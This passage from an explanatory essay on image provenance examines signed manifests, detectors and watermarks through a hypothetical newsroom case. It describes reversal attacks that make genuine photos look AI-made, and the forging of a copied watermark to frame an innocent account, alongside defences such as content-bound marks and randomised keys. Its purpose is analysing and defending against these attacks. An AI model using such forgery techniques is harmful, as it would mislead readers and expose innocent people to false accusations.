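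The revocation also affected honest photographers. A certificate doesn't show which of its signatures came from the flaw, so a validator that checks for revocation may reject a genuine news photograph along with the fakes. A validator that doesn't check will accept both, and Golaszewski and colleagues found one still ignoring the revocation months later.

The forger could have used a flawed camera like this to give the picture of the injured worker a camera's signature, while the employee's genuine picture carried a mark indicating that AI had altered it. A reader who relied on the records alone would have trusted the wrong picture.

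### Making real pictures look synthetic

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for attacks that swap real and fake in this way. In one of their examples, the attacker makes an AI image, removes its manifest and watermark, and signs it with a certificate stolen from a device, adding a statement that a camera captured it. A validator can catch this only if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. In another, the attacker changes the date in a photograph's ordinary, unsigned metadata so that an old disaster seems to be happening now. A checking tool that shows only signed data would not display the false date.

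The best attack for the factory's managers would leave the genuine file untouched. They could upload the picture of the door to an AI system and ask for a close imitation. A detector would correctly report the imitation as synthetic, and the managers could use that result to dispute the original. Young and colleagues say that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against such claims. The newsroom could sign its copy before publication and include a time-stamp to show that its version came first.

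Someone could also take a photographer's unsigned picture and sign a copy of it as AI-generated. Young and colleagues suggest that a shared store of manifests could help, because the forged record could be compared with the photographer's earlier one. This would help only photographers who sign and store their pictures, and those who need anonymity may have good reasons to do neither.

### How a copied watermark could implicate an innocent account

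A version of the attack that removed Gaussian Shading and similar marks can also add them. With one leaked image, the attacker can give an unmarked picture a watermark that the detector accepts almost every time, with an AUC of nearly 1. If the mark only names an AI company, the forgery embarrasses the company. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who generates hateful text with an open model and adds a provider's mark to blame that provider.

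If the mark contains an account number, the forgery points to a customer. In the factory case, this could happen as follows:

1. The blurring tool hides the employee's account number in the picture of the door, which the newsroom publishes.
2. Someone transfers the mark from that picture to an illegal image made with an open model, and posts it.
3. Investigators run the detector, which finds a valid number.
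4. The AI company looks up the number and gives them the employee's details.

The company's log could make matters worse by confirming that the employee used the tool that week. Young and colleagues warn in a footnote that a successful forgery returns a valid identifier belonging to another piece of media. The attacker doesn't need to know who the employee is, and the employee may learn of the forgery only from the police.

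The best defence is to compare the illegal image with what the account produced. If the company has kept the blurred picture or its fingerprint, it can see that the illegal image doesn't match. But if it has kept only the link between the number and the account, it no longer has the evidence that would clear the employee. A company that embeds account numbers would therefore have to keep some record of each output for as long as the number can be traced to a person. This conflicts with deleting logs early to protect privacy, although a fingerprint reveals less than the picture.

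Other defences are built into the mark. *MetaSeal* (2025) proposes a cryptographic watermark that depends on the picture's content, so a mark copied to another picture doesn't match it. Randomised key selection picks one key from a pool for each request. Forgers who learn the pattern from many outputs are likely to mix several keys, and the detector treats two or more keys in one file as evidence of manipulation. A mark copied from a single picture contains only one key, so this second defence probably wouldn't protect the employee.

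Forgery also helps the guilty, because once people know that marks can be copied, an offender whose account number appears in an illegal image can say that someone else put it there. Prosecutors would then need other evidence, such as files on the suspect's phone or the provider's copy of the original output.

### Does tracing burden only the law-abiding?

The most determined forgers can avoid tracing by working at home, but many offenders take few precautions, so tracing can affect them as well as people who have nothing to hide. The table compares offenders with a source like the employee, on the assumption that the hosted tool marks its output with the company's name and that the company keeps a log.

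| Person | Likely behaviour | What the company's mark and log can do | What an account number in the file would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless offender | Uses a hosted tool with a real account and posts the result | Usually lead to the account, if the company can search its outputs | A direct link if the company can't search |
| Moderately skilled offender | Has another model reword or redraw the output of a hosted tool, or installs a simple open one | Help only if police already have a suspect who used a hosted tool | Nothing, if the mark is gone |
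| Determined offender | Uses open models throughout and posts from false accounts | Nothing | Possibly a false lead to someone else |
| Source | Uses a hosted tool with a real account, unaware of any mark | Expose the source to anyone who can compel the company | Exposure to anyone who obtains the list of accounts |

Some offenders are clearly careless, as the charges in the Grok case suggest, and organised groups can be too. WITNESS describes private use of open weights as where motivated disinformation actors operate, but the covert operation that OpenAI banned in June 2026 had used ChatGPT accounts. Young and colleagues expect watermarks and fingerprints to help investigators against unsophisticated attackers, though state actors could defeat all three of their methods.

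There is no reliable estimate of how much harmful content comes from hosted tools and how much from open ones, so claims that most offenders use open models, or that most don't, are guesses. Companies can count what they catch on their own servers, but nobody can count what people make on their own computers. Court cases also overrepresent hosted tools, since an account makes a suspect easier to find. Content found online doesn't settle the question either, because researchers usually can't tell whether an unmarked file lost its marks or never had any.

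More intrusive tracing would also shift the balance. OpenAI reportedly worried about losing users, which suggests that some people avoid tools that mark their output even when the mark doesn't identify them. If hosted tools put account numbers in every picture, some offenders would switch to open models, and tracing would catch fewer of them. Every remaining customer would still risk being exposed or having their mark copied.

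An account number in the file therefore adds most in the narrow set of cases where the offender used a hosted tool with a traceable account, left the mark intact, and made something the company can't find in its own records. Better search of stored outputs would shrink that set further, but it would mean keeping more data about everyone.

The employee can use an open model too. A program running on the employee's computer could blur the four faces without sending the unblurred photograph to a company, creating a log entry or adding an account number. Drawing black rectangles over the faces in an ordinary drawing program would do the same. Without the blurring tool's signed statement of what it changed, readers would have to rely on the newsroom's word. The employee would also have to know about the risk before uploading the photograph, since switching tools afterwards wouldn't remove the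 company's copy.
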